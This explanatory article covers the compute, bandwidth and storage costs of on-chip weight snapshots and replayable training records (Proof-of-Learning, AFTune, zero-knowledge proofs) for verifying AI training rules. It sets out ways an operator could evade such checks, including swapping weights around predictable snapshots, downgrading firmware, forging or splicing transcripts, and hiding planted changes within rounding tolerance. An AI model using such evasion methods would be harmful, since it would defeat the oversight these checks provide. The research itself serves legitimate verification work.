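# The cost of weight snapshots and activity logs on AI accelerators

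## What is recorded on an AI accelerator and what it costs

An AI accelerator, or chip, such as the NVIDIA H100, is a data-centre processor for training and running AI models. Several proposals for overseeing AI development would have these chips keep records of their own work. The record might be a short fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory at a random moment, a full copy of that model, or a log of how busy the chip was and which programs it ran. A government or treaty body could later compare the records with what the chips' owner had declared. Recording takes time, bandwidth and disk space away from the work the owner bought the chip to do. The amount depends mainly on what the chip records and how often.

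### Why keep records at all

Rules on AI training are hard to check from outside. A government might require developers to report every training run above a certain amount of computation, or forbid runs that would produce models with certain dangerous abilities. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that permitted and forbidden runs need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data, so an inspector walking through the data centre could not tell them apart.

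The operator runs the chips, and the verifier checks the operator's compliance (many papers write Prover and Verifier). The verifier may be a national regulator looking at a company, or an international body looking at a state. Shavit treats the operator as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that may gain by breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still look compliant. Much depends on this assumption. An operator that did not mind exposure could refuse to hand over its records, and the verifier would take the refusal as a sign of guilt, much as a financial auditor would. An operator that wants to look compliant has to explain what its chips were doing, and a record made on the chip at a moment the operator could not predict limits the explanations it can give.

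*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the verifier's task in two: confirming that declared computing took place as the operator described it, and confirming that no large undeclared computing took place, in either known or hidden data centres. Records on chips help with declared work and with undeclared work in known data centres. They don't help with chips the verifier doesn't know about, which is why Shavit also wants governments to track chips from the factory onwards.

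Baker and colleagues are concerned with large uses of computing, in which thousands of chips work for several months. A run of that size offers many chances to record a chip while it is working on the run. This makes sparse recording conceivable, because no single chip has to keep a continuous record.

### Weights, shards and steps

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has too many of them for one chip. One trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2,000 gigabytes (GB), or 25 times the memory of an H100, not counting the other data that training must keep in memory. Engineers therefore divide the weights among many chips. Each chip's part is called its weight shard and contains millions or billions of values, according to Shavit.

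Training then proceeds in steps. At each step the chips process a batch of training data, work out how each weight should change to reduce the model's error, exchange their results and update their shards. In this method, called synchronous training, a chip cannot start the next step until it has the results it needs from the others. The group can therefore run only as fast as its slowest chip, and a chip that stops to make a record may delay many chips that are not recording.

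This arrangement also helps a verifier, because the chips update their shards at every step, so each chip's memory always contains a current result of the run. Shavit describes the shard as the nearly deterministic product of the code, the settings and the sequence of training data. There are so many possible shards that nobody would arrive at the same one by accident. A record of one chip's shard at one moment, called a weight snapshot, can therefore serve as evidence about the whole run if the operator can be made to produce a training history that leads to it.

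### The path from memory to disk

The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory, the chip's fast memory. They leave the chip over a link to the host, the ordinary computer that sends the chip work. From there they can go to disks in the same server, or over a network to storage shared by the whole cluster. Chips exchange their training results by other routes, using NVLink (NVIDIA's connection between chips) within a server or rack and a cluster network between servers or racks.

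NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for cloud providers, describes one network for traffic between racks of chips, another mainly for storage, and a slow third one for managing the machines, in addition to NVLink inside each rack. A snapshot sent to shared storage therefore does not have to compete with training traffic on the network between racks. On an H100, the two can still share a link before they reach these networks, because the chip's only external connections are NVLink and one PCIe link (the standard connection inside servers).

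Makers quote capacities and speeds for a chip, a pair of chips, a server or a whole cluster. The table below divides these figures to give one chip's share. The memory and link figures for the H100 and Rubin come from NVIDIA. Rubin is the chip in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which is now in full production. Some sources still give earlier figures for Rubin. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* lists its memory speed as 22 terabytes (TB) per second, while NVIDIA's current specification lists 19.2.

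| One chip's share | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of that memory | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink to other chips | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Link to the host | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Host memory | 250 GB | up to 750 GB |
| Network, each way | 50 GB/s | 225 GB/s |
| Local data disks | 3.84 TB at about 6 GB/s | one drive bay |
| Shared storage, writing | 27 to 242 MB/s | 78 to 244 MB/s |

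The H100's 128 GB/s of bandwidth to the host is the sum of both directions, so about 64 GB/s is available to copy data off the chip. Two Rubin chips share a 1.8 TB/s host link. If that figure also counts both directions, each chip has about 450 GB/s to copy data out.

The H100 column gives the host memory and disks of the DGX H100, an eight-chip server that NVIDIA lists with 2 TB of memory and eight data disks of 3.84 TB each. IBM (2026), which supplies storage for such servers, gives the combined throughput of one server's disks as more than 50 GB/s. For Rubin, GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* shows a four-chip server with four data disk bays, and the capacity depends on the disks the buyer installs.

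NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* rates the H100 server's network connections at 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s) in each direction. The newer ports in NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* run at twice that speed. The table's 225 GB/s for Rubin is half of NVIDIA's two-way total for all of a chip's networking.

Shared storage is the slowest part of the path. For a cluster unit of H100 servers, NVIDIA's *Storage Architecture* recommends a total write speed of 7, 20 or 62 GB/s, depending on the workload. NVIDIA puts 32 servers, or 256 chips, in each unit, so each chip gets between 27 and 242 MB/s if all of them write at once. For Rubin chips, NVIDIA's *High Performance Storage Architecture* recommends 45 or about 141 GB/s per 72 servers. Each server has eight chips, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*, so 576 chips share that speed. These are guidelines for buyers,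 and an operator could pay for faster storage.

An H100 can read its own memory about fifty times faster than it can send the contents to the host, and the host link is at least 260 times faster than the chip's share of the recommended shared storage. Processing the memory in place on the chip is therefore much faster than copying it elsewhere.

The gap between memory speed and shared storage speed also widened from the H100 to Rubin. Rubin can read its whole memory in less time than an H100 can, because it has 3.6 times as much memory but reads it 5.7 times faster. The top recommendation for shared storage is still about 240 MB/s per chip, so saving the whole memory there takes about 3.6 times as long.

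Operators already accept some recording overhead because they regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a training run's full state that let it resume after a fault. NVIDIA notes in both storage guides that training typically stops while the cluster writes a checkpoint.

### A hash and a full copy

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a public formula computes from data of any size. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces 32-byte hashes. Changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find other data with the same hash. No one can work back from the hash to the weights either, so the operator can share it without revealing the model.

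For an H100 with a full memory, the choice is between recording 32 bytes and recording 80 GB, a ratio of 2.5 billion to one. For Rubin, the ratio is 9 billion to one. The weight shard is smaller than the full memory, which also holds working data during training, but it can still be tens of gigabytes. Recording only the shard saves space but, as Shavit acknowledges, the chip must then identify which regions of memory hold the weights, and these differ between programs.

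The chip has to read all 80 GB to compute the 32-byte hash, just as it would to copy the data. Hashing only reduces the amount of data then sent over the links and stored on disk. Even the management network in NVIDIA's guide for cloud providers, which gives each tray of four chips one gigabit per second, could easily carry the hashes.

A hash is useful as evidence only when the operator produces data that the verifier can hash and compare, because the hash alone reveals nothing about the weights. Somebody must have kept those data or be able to regenerate them to the last bit. If the training is repeated and the result differs even slightly, for instance through rounding, its hash will be unrelated to the original hash. With a full copy, the verifier could see how close the two results are. In Shavit's design, the operator stores the full copy on its own disks and the verifier gets the hash,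 which prevents the operator from swapping the copy later.

### Chip time, data moved and data kept

Recording uses chip time, bandwidth and storage. In Shavit's design, the chip freezes briefly while it takes a snapshot. Moving the data occupies links that the operator may want for other purposes, and keeping it fills disks for as long as the verifier may still ask for it. A snapshot of only a hash uses chip time and almost no bandwidth or storage, while a full copy uses all three. Overhead is the share of useful computing time, bandwidth or money that recording takes away.

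Two quantities determine the cost in chip time. The snapshot rate, f, is the average number of snapshots that a chip takes per day. The pause time, d, is the number of seconds for which the chip stops useful work to take one. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single chip working alone loses this fraction of its time:

overhead = f × d / 86,400

Shavit's worked examples use f = 0.1, or one snapshot every ten days on average. If each pause lasts 10 seconds (an assumed figure, not a measurement), the chip loses an average of one second a day, or about 0.0012% of its time. With a snapshot every hour (f = 24) and the same pause, it loses four minutes a day, or 0.28%. The loss is proportional to both snapshot frequency and pause length, so an operator that halves the pause can take twice as many snapshots for the same loss.

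Another unit for losses is the chip-day, which is one accelerator working for one day. If 10,000 chips each pause for 10 seconds once a day, and no chip has to wait for another, together they lose a little over one chip-day per day.

The formula assumes that the chip had useful work to do when the snapshot began and that it returns to full speed immediately afterward. Random timing does not change the average. The formula also assumes that the chip works alone, which is its least realistic assumption for actual training. For a synchronous cluster, it gives only the loss of the chip that paused.

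### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about what to record. Shavit proposes recording weights, with a training history to explain them. Baker and colleagues compare recording on the chip with recording by outside devices, such as power sensors and network taps, which intercept traffic between chips. They judge that on-chip recording gives the fullest view of what a chip did but poses unsolved security problems, and that operators might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Outside devices could be added to chips already in use, but they too need technology that nobody has yet built or tested.

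How often to record is a second point of contention, tied to who bears the burden. Taking snapshots more often uses more of the operator's chip time. Taking them less often reduces this but leaves more chips without an incriminating snapshot, so the verifier has to inspect more chips to be equally sure of finding one. Full copies fill the operator's disks. Network taps and power sensors do not interfere with the chip, but they require new equipment and separate trusted computers to analyse the data, and the operator and the verifier would have to agree on who buys them.

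## The case for rare random snapshots of the weights

Shavit proposes that each chip take snapshots so rarely that the operator loses almost no computing time. At his example rate of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a 30-day run on 1,000 chips would produce about 3,000 snapshots. One could be enough to expose a forbidden run, provided that the verifier inspects the chip that took it and can link the snapshot to the run.

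### What the chip does

The chip's firmware, the low-level software that its maker supplies, controls the procedure:

1. At every clock cycle there is a very small chance that the firmware starts a snapshot. When it does, it interrupts the running program and briefly freezes the chip.
2. The chip sends a copy of its weight shard to the host, which saves it in the operator's own long-term storage.
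3. The firmware hashes the same regions of memory, using a hash function that both parties have agreed on in public.
4. The firmware stores the hash in permanent memory on the chip, where nothing else can write. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash with its private key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
5. The chip resumes work. If it sent the hash to a server, it first has to wait for the server to confirm receipt.
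6. Later, the verifier takes the hash and asks the operator for the data behind it. Only the original shard will give the same hash.

Freezing the chip during the copy keeps the snapshot consistent. Training overwrites the weights at every step, so if the chip kept working, the copy could mix weights from different steps into a combination that would never occur in an honest training run.

Keeping the hash on the chip suits data centres with no outside connection, but the verifier then has to read it from the chip. Sending it to a server adds a network round trip to every pause, and a chip that lost contact with the server mid-snapshot would stay paused. The chip has enough space for the hashes, since 0.1 snapshots a day produce about 37 hashes a year, which take up 1.2 kilobytes.

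Protecting that small memory is harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for memory that keeps its contents without power and that only one component of the chip can read or change. It suggests putting ordinary flash memory in a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply, because attackers can cause errors in a chip by disturbing its power. However, it leaves the reliability of such memory to further research.

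### Why the moment must be random

If every chip took its snapshot at noon, an operator with a forbidden run could copy the real weights to the host just beforehand, leave harmless ones in their place and restore the real ones afterwards. At 64 GB/s each way, an H100 could move a full 80 GB memory out to its host and back in about 2.5 seconds, so the swap would barely delay the run.

With random timing, the operator doesn't know when to make the swap. At 0.1 snapshots a day, the chance of a snapshot in any given second is about 1 in 864,000, whether the chip took its last one a minute or a month ago, so the operator has no safe period after a snapshot to use the chip for forbidden work.

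Random timing also produces uneven gaps between snapshots. Shavit assumes that snapshots follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events. With an average gap of ten days, about 5% of chips would then go 30 days without a snapshot. The verifier has to allow for these chips when deciding how many to inspect.

The chip itself should also choose the random snapshot times. Shavit considers having a trusted server order the snapshots, which might allow fewer of them, but the operator could then swap the weights before passing the server's signal to the chip. He says this problem would have to be solved first.

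### Why one shard can identify a run

A shard can serve as a fingerprint because two different runs would almost never produce the same one. Even a shard with only a million values, each 0 or 1, would have 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible versions, a number with about 300,000 digits. An operator that has to explain a hash can't make up a harmless shard, because its hash wouldn't match. It has to hand over the real shard and supply a training history that produces it.

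The shard is only part of the model, so an operator might keep the real shard and invent a different model around it. Shavit thinks this would probably be as hard as forging a history for the whole model, as long as the shard contains weights from more than one layer. An operator starting from nothing would have to invent a plausible history for the shard. An operator starting from the real history would have to invent data that produced exactly the same inputs and corrections for the shard at every step, while the invented model still appeared to learn. This argument is an intuition, and Shavit leaves provably secure methods to future work.

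The operator could also lie much more simply by claiming that the shard was the random starting point of a run, before any training. The hash would match, so the verifier also needs a way to test the run's claimed history.

### Why the cost might be low

Shavit wants snapshots to be as rare as possible while chips in a large run still reliably hold a relevant one. He expects hashing to add little overhead if the firmware can use the chip's main processor, which is built to process large amounts of data. He gives no measured pause time, and his expectation covers only the hash, not the full copy, which has to cross the much slower link to the host.

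The unmeasured length of each pause hardly matters for a chip working alone, because at 0.1 snapshots a day, each pause would have to last 2.4 hours to take up 1% of the chip's time. It matters much more in synchronous training, where a cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 1,000 snapshots a day. Shavit acknowledges that freezing could become expensive if all the other chips have to wait each time.

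He expects the running costs of the whole system to grow in proportion to the operator's total computing, so large and small operators would lose about the same share of their computing. That would not hold if every pause stopped the whole cluster, because doubling the number of chips would double the number of stops, and each stop would idle twice as many chips.

### What the open problems add to the cost

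Programs keep the weights in different places, so Shavit suggests that the chip log the memory regions that supposedly hold them, along with a copy of the compiled program it is running. The verifier could later compare that program with the operator's source code and check how it uses memory. A compiled program is normally far smaller than the weights, so logging it should add little to the pause, but somebody has to check it without revealing the code. A more invasive option is for a trusted server to check and sign each program before the chip runs it, much as Apple does with iPhone apps. Developers would then have to wait for approval whenever they changed that code.

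An operator may also disguise its weights. Baker and colleagues list finding disguised weights and data as an open research problem. Recording the whole memory would make the copy larger, and the verifier would still have to find the weights in it later.

**Telling training from other work.** The same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and the firmware can't easily distinguish these from training. All chips could take snapshots whatever they are running, and the verifier could sort them later, but this would add overhead to work that the rules don't cover, and the operator would have to store those snapshots too. Alternatively, the compilers that build other kinds of programs could sign their output. Inference, in which a finished model answers requests, is easier to handle because its weights are also in memory and the verifier could check them in a similar way.

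Shavit would also have operators keep histories for small training runs if the verifier might sample the chips involved, because a shard without a history could come from a run of any size.

Compliance could be too much of a burden for teaching and small research projects, so Shavit accepts that some chips will have to run without the logging firmware until there is a reliable way to recognise large-scale training. These chips would have no overhead, but the verifier would not know what they were running. The verifier could press operators to open more of their chips to monitoring over time. Limiting the connections between exempt chips might keep them out of large runs, but the verifier would then need a way to confirm how the operator had wired them.

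To ensure that snapshots are taken, the chip must refuse any firmware without a valid signature, and its maker must sign only versions that take them. NVIDIA used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. Shavit points out several ways around these safeguards. An operator could return to an older signed version that doesn't take snapshots, so the chip has to block such downgrades. The operator could also delay installing the snapshot version until just before an inspection, so the chip may have to report its version earlier. A chipmaker working with the operator could build in a hidden way to turn snapshots off.

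These protections need not lengthen the pause, but they require suitable hardware and inspections. Shavit assumes that an operator with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat a chip's defences. He relies on inspectors to find the damage, since most such attacks leave physical traces that are very hard to hide.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips, or of the next generation, are strong enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies, and note that engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. To show what replacing insecure chips might cost, they multiply 4 million H100s by $30,000 each and get $120 billion. Pausing the chips for snapshots would cost far less. If each pause lasted 10 seconds (an assumed figure) and no chip had to wait for another, 4 million chips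 taking 0.1 snapshots a day would together lose the work of about 46 chips, worth $1.4 million at the same price.

### How close the hardware is

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years. They rate a registry of training histories kept by the data centre as highly feasible within a year. They think on-chip logging may make such a registry more secure, especially if the chips are well protected, and is probably worth trying on existing chips too.

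This is compatible with the doubts of Baker and colleagues, because even imperfect logging forces a cheating operator to tamper with many chips, any of which an inspector might examine. Such logging is a weaker safeguard against a state that can disable it without leaving traces.

More recently, researchers have looked at which component could take the snapshots. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose FlexHEG, which puts the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This guarantee processor checks what the accelerator does. They are confident that some version of FlexHEG is technically feasible but expect that early ones may have to compromise on security.

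*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the companion report on the engineering, adopts random memory snapshots as one way to check a workload. Petrie and Aarne consider snapshots simpler to build than fully automatic checks. However, they worry that operators would have to share sensitive information for the audit, and that skilled engineers might need a lot of time to make sure that a program hid nothing. To limit these burdens, the operator could keep the records on site and release them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder.

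Existing NVIDIA accelerators have a small management processor on the main chip, the GPU System Processor, which according to Petrie and Aarne has full access to the memory controllers. New firmware might be able to use it to take snapshots without new hardware, although the chipmaker would have to help write and sign that firmware. To keep the overhead of hashing as low as Shavit expects, the firmware would also have to run the hashing on the accelerator's main processor.

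A separate device could read the memory from outside the chip, through a spare PCIe slot or the network card. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA supports such access for other companies' devices, but a sophisticated operator might substitute false data before it reaches the device. When they wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, which protects data while the chip processes it, blocked this access. On an H100, reading the full memory over the host link would take at least 1.25 seconds, and the chip would have to stay frozen throughout for the snapshot to be consistent. An existing FlexHEG prototype measures the chip's power use, which requires no access to its memory.

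Building the guarantee processor into new accelerators would give it better access to the data and make it harder to remove. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in processors would reach most frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. That includes one to four years to change the designs, then the time it takes older chips to fall out of use.

In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes placing a small open-source chip underneath the stacks of high-bandwidth memory, where it could monitor the data going in and out and take snapshots without anyone having to trust the accelerator. The same design could fit accelerators from several makers because they use a common memory standard, and its position under the memory would make it hard to tamper with. Manufacturers would have to include the chip during assembly, so it would not help with accelerators already in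 use.

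## The case for saving enough to replay the training run

A verifier that has the weight shard behind a snapshot still doesn't know what the other shards contain or how many there are, so Shavit considers a shard useless on its own. To use it, the verifier has to test the training history that the operator supplies. On this view, the pause on the chip may be a small part of the overhead, because the operator must also keep large records until the verifier has inspected them, and someone must repeat part of the training.

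### What the records contain

Shavit calls this history a training transcript. It contains the run's code and settings, the training data in the order the chips processed them, and checkpoints saved during the run. The settings include the random seed, the number a program uses to generate all its random choices. Many training programs also keep running averages for each weight to decide how much to change it, and the checkpoints must include these. A checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes.

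Shavit argues that verifying a run by repeating all of it from a full transcript, though possible in principle, would not work. It would take as much computing as the original training, and operators would not want to hand over their data and weights. Small differences in how hardware rounds numbers would make the repeat drift from the original. An operator might also be able to construct a false transcript that leads to the same shard. Shavit therefore builds on an earlier method that repeats only short segments and accepts a close result.

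### How Proof-of-Learning works

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed the method for other purposes. They wanted a developer to be able to prove that it had trained a model that somebody else claimed, and a company to be able to check training it had handed to untrusted computers. In the terms of operator and verifier, it works like this:

1. The operator draws the starting weights at random from a distribution that it names.
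2. At every training step it records the settings, which data it used and a hash of those data. Every k steps it also saves the weights.
3. It encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that it cannot change the record later.
4. The verifier runs a statistical test on the starting weights to see whether they fit the named distribution.
5. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves in each epoch, which is one pass through the training data.
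6. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps with the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. It accepts the segment if the distance between them is within a tolerance.

The test in step 4 detects when an operator passes off a trained shard as the random starting point of a run. Jia and colleagues tried it on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, two small image-recognition networks. On average, ResNet-20's weights failed the test after seven training steps and ResNet-50's after one, when both models were still barely better than guessing.

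Step 5 is meant to catch spliced records. A thief with a stolen model could train a new model briefly from a random start, train the stolen one a little further, and join the two records. The joined record would contain thousands of genuine steps and one false one. In a run with 390 steps per epoch, checking one random step per epoch would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the splice. But the weights changed much more at the splice than in any genuine step, so checking the largest change in each epoch was enough. Somebody who knew Q could hide the splice by making at least Q huge but genuine changes in every epoch. Jia and colleagues suggest adding random checks, or looking for the sudden drops in performance that such changes would probably cause.

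### How far apart to save checkpoints

As k grows, the operator saves fewer checkpoints, but the verifier has to repeat more steps for each check. Jia and colleagues trained their networks for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. The table shows how much the operator stores and how many steps the verifier repeats for a run of that length. It assumes a model with 25 million weights, roughly the size of ResNet-50, at four bytes per weight, and a verifier that checks one segment per epoch.

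| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints | Storage | Share of training repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 200 | 20 GB | 100% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 200 GB | 10% |
| 1 | 78,000 | 7.8 TB | 0.26% |

Jia and colleagues point out that developers commonly save a checkpoint every epoch, so the first row needs no extra storage. But each epoch is then a single segment, and a verifier that checks one segment per epoch repeats the entire run. The verifier can reduce this work only by skipping epochs, and it would miss anything false in the ones it skips. Storing each weight in two bytes would halve the storage in every row, with little loss of accuracy in the check.

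The verifier also needs the training data for the steps it repeats. In the last row, it repeats very few steps, but because the run makes 200 passes through the same data, those steps use about 40% of the dataset, according to the paper's formula. In a run that uses each piece of data once, the share of data needed would equal the share of steps repeated.

For a larger example, suppose that 10,000 chips train for 30 days and save a checkpoint every hour. Repeating one of the 720 segments takes 10,000 chip-hours, or 0.14% of the run's computing. A cluster of 100 equally fast chips would need about four days, if the model fits on it. Repeating ten segments chosen at random would take that cluster six weeks. If the operator had invented a tenth of the record, those ten checks would have about a 65% chance of including an invented segment. If it had invented only one segment, the chance would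 be 1.4%.

A weight snapshot gives the verifier a better point in the run to check. The verifier loads the last checkpoint before the snapshot, repeats the training up to the step at which the operator says the snapshot was taken, and compares the result with the shard. With hourly checkpoints, this means repeating half an hour of the original run on average. A match links the shard to the part of the training record around it, but the verifier needs other checks to test the rest of the record.

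### How close is close enough

Repeating a segment of training rarely gives exactly the same weights. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly, and later steps carry the differences forward. Jia and colleagues measured the gap as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. For ResNet-20, repeating a single step gave a gap of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, gave a gap of about 0.96, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be.

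The tolerance has to be above the largest honest gap and well below 1. Frequent checkpoints keep the honest gap small, so the verifier can set a strict tolerance. Sparse checkpoints require a looser one, which gives an operator more room to alter the weights without failing the check.

Jia and colleagues also tried a software setting that forces many operations to run in a fixed order. For ResNet-20, it reduced the gap for the whole run to about 0.57, but training became much slower and the model lost more than a percentage point of accuracy. The gap did not shrink for ResNet-50. They concluded that a verifier could not reproduce an entire run.

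In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) tried to control these hardware differences instead of tolerating them. Exact repetition would reduce storage as well as improve security. Jia and colleagues (2021) had considered storing hashes in place of weights but rejected the idea because of the rounding differences. If a repeat matched to the last bit, the operator could keep a full checkpoint only occasionally, with 32-byte hashes in between. The verifier could also compare the repeat directly with the hash from the chip, without needing the operator's copy of the shard.

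### A stricter requirement

Proof-of-Learning was meant to stop a thief who has the finished model but not its training history. The thief gains only if forging a history takes less compute than training the model. Later papers described forgeries that passed the original checks, and Shavit noted in 2023 that the field still relied on rules of thumb without security proofs. An operator subject to a training rule is also a more capable opponent than a thief, because it can start its forgery from the true transcript and may be willing to pay for a second run to hide the first.

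Shavit therefore defines a stricter requirement, Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A protocol that meets it has two parts, the rules for what the operator must save and report, and the verifier's tests. The tests must accept a true transcript with high probability. They must also withstand spoofs. A spoof is a transcript that differs from the true one by more than a set number of added or removed data points, or by more than a set distance in its settings. Shavit describes the protocol's strength with two quantities:

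- J is the most computing time that the tests can take.
- F is the computing time that a forger needs at a minimum to produce a spoof that passes with more than a set probability.

A good protocol has a small J and an F well above the cost of the original run. Shavit has not yet found one, but suggests several rules that would make forgery harder. The operator would have to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a known formula, which would stop it from reporting one long run as a series of short ones, each starting where the last ended. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some methods of detecting nuclear activity, so that the operator would have to submit a transcript without knowing which tests it had to pass.

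The chip could also log a hash of the planned settings and data at the start of the run. The operator doesn't yet know what weights the snapshots will contain, so it can't design a false training history that ends at those weights.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops some of these ideas into working tests. The operator commits to the random seed in advance. The verifier then relies on the tendency of a model to overfit temporarily to data it has just seen, performing better on them than on comparable data. If the operator claims that a batch came just before a checkpoint, the checkpoint should show this temporary advantage on that batch. The verifier can check by running the saved model on the data, without repeating the training. As a rule of thumb, this takes about a third of the computation of a training step. In the paper's experiments,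 the procedures caught all the attacks then known from the Proof-of-Learning literature. But a forger who knows the new tests can design around them, and the result doesn't establish a minimum for F.

The approach also leaves a large gap. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol of Choi and colleagues doesn't work when the operator cannot know all the data before training. This happens in reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts at a task become its training data. The operator can still save those attempts as they arise, and the verifier can repeat the weight updates that followed. But the verifier would lose the protection of an advance commitment, and would need another way to check that the model really produced the attempts.

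### What recording cost on language models

Jia and colleagues worked with networks that fit easily on one chip. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later measured the overhead of replayable records for language models with 8 and 14 billion weights in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. Their system, AFTune, lets a customer check that a cloud provider fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further on the customer's data) as agreed.

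The customer's check runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the provider can't tamper with. In the paper's setup, this environment had only 16 GB of memory, too little for the whole model. AFTune therefore divides the training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers over a few steps. The provider saves the values that pass between blocks and hashes them during training. Later, the customer picks blocks at random, and the protected processor repeats each one separately.

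The table gives the measured costs for 2,048 training samples, using a simple training method called stochastic gradient descent.

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
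| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

Larger blocks reduce the extra time and storage the provider needs, but each block takes longer to check and gives rounding differences more steps to build up. Training with AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight, raised the extra time for the 8-billion-parameter model from 21% to 33% in the middle configuration, and storage from 146 to 207 GB.

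Most of the extra time went into hashing, during which training paused. This is compatible with Shavit's expectation that hashing adds little overhead, because AFTune hashes data at every training step, while his chips would each hash their memory about once in ten days.

Storage on this scale would be impractical for a long run. The 8-billion-parameter model produced 146 GB in 76 seconds, or about 166 TB a day. Much of this is because the protected processor has too little memory to hold the whole model, so the provider has to save the values passing between layers as well as the weights. When Jin and colleagues trained only a small add-on to the same model (a method called LoRA), the system saved almost no weights but still stored 115 GB. A verifier with enough trusted chips to hold the whole model could replay from checkpoints alone, without saving these intermediate values.

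The protected processor is also slow. In the middle configuration, the run for the 8-billion-parameter model has at least 128 blocks. Checking them all one after another would take about 1 hour 43 minutes, while the training itself takes 63 seconds without recording. Several processors could share the work, and checking a sample is often enough. Checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of exposing a provider that skipped half of the training steps. Small changes are much harder to find. If the provider tampered with a fifth of the weights at a single step, a customer who checked 30% of the blocks would have about an even chance of noticing.

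Jin and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide changes within the tolerance. In training, changes large enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences between honest runs. When the finished model was answering requests, some harmful changes were as small as the rounding differences in the common two-byte number format, so the researchers recommend using at least four-byte numbers for checks at that stage.

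Their customer supplies the training data and knows the hash of the starting model, so any substitution would cause a mismatch. A regulator would lack this advantage because it gets both from the operator. Replay can show that the reported data produce the reported weights, but the regulator must also examine the data to see whether they were permitted, and it still needs the snapshots to show that the chips did this run and not another.

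### Who repeats the training

An operator will not want the verifier to see its data and weights. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The operator first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. Later, it loads the real transcript onto the cluster, which checks that the hashes match, reruns the chosen segments and reports only the outcome.

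Shavit expects such clusters to be difficult to maintain because they must stay compatible with the operator's training systems. He suggests that the operator could do more of the work itself. The verifier might ask for additional checkpoints between two saved ones, each with a lower error than the last. The operator could recompute these easily only if the original transcript was genuine, and a smaller trusted cluster could then check them. The operator would still have to spend chip time on the recomputation, and nobody has shown that such requests reliably expose forgeries.

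### Proof without a rerun

An operator can avoid the rerun by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that it carried out a specified computation correctly without revealing the weights or data. The verifier can check the proof within milliseconds or seconds, without a trusted cluster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the existing systems and finds that the obstacle is producing the proofs.

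To prove that it ran a computation correctly, the operator translates the computation into equations between whole numbers. It fixes the weights and intermediate results with a commitment, a short fingerprint that it can later use to prove their values at chosen points. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The verifier checks these sums through a series of random challenges, each of which halves the amount left to check. For operations that are awkward to write as equations, the operator shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table agreed in advance.

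The proving times that Xia and colleagues collected come from different hardware and settings, so they can be compared only roughly. For LoRA training of models with 3 to 13 billion weights, the VeriLoRA system took 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step on an NVIDIA A100, the chip that preceded the H100. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Another system, VFT, took 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips, for a model of unstated size.

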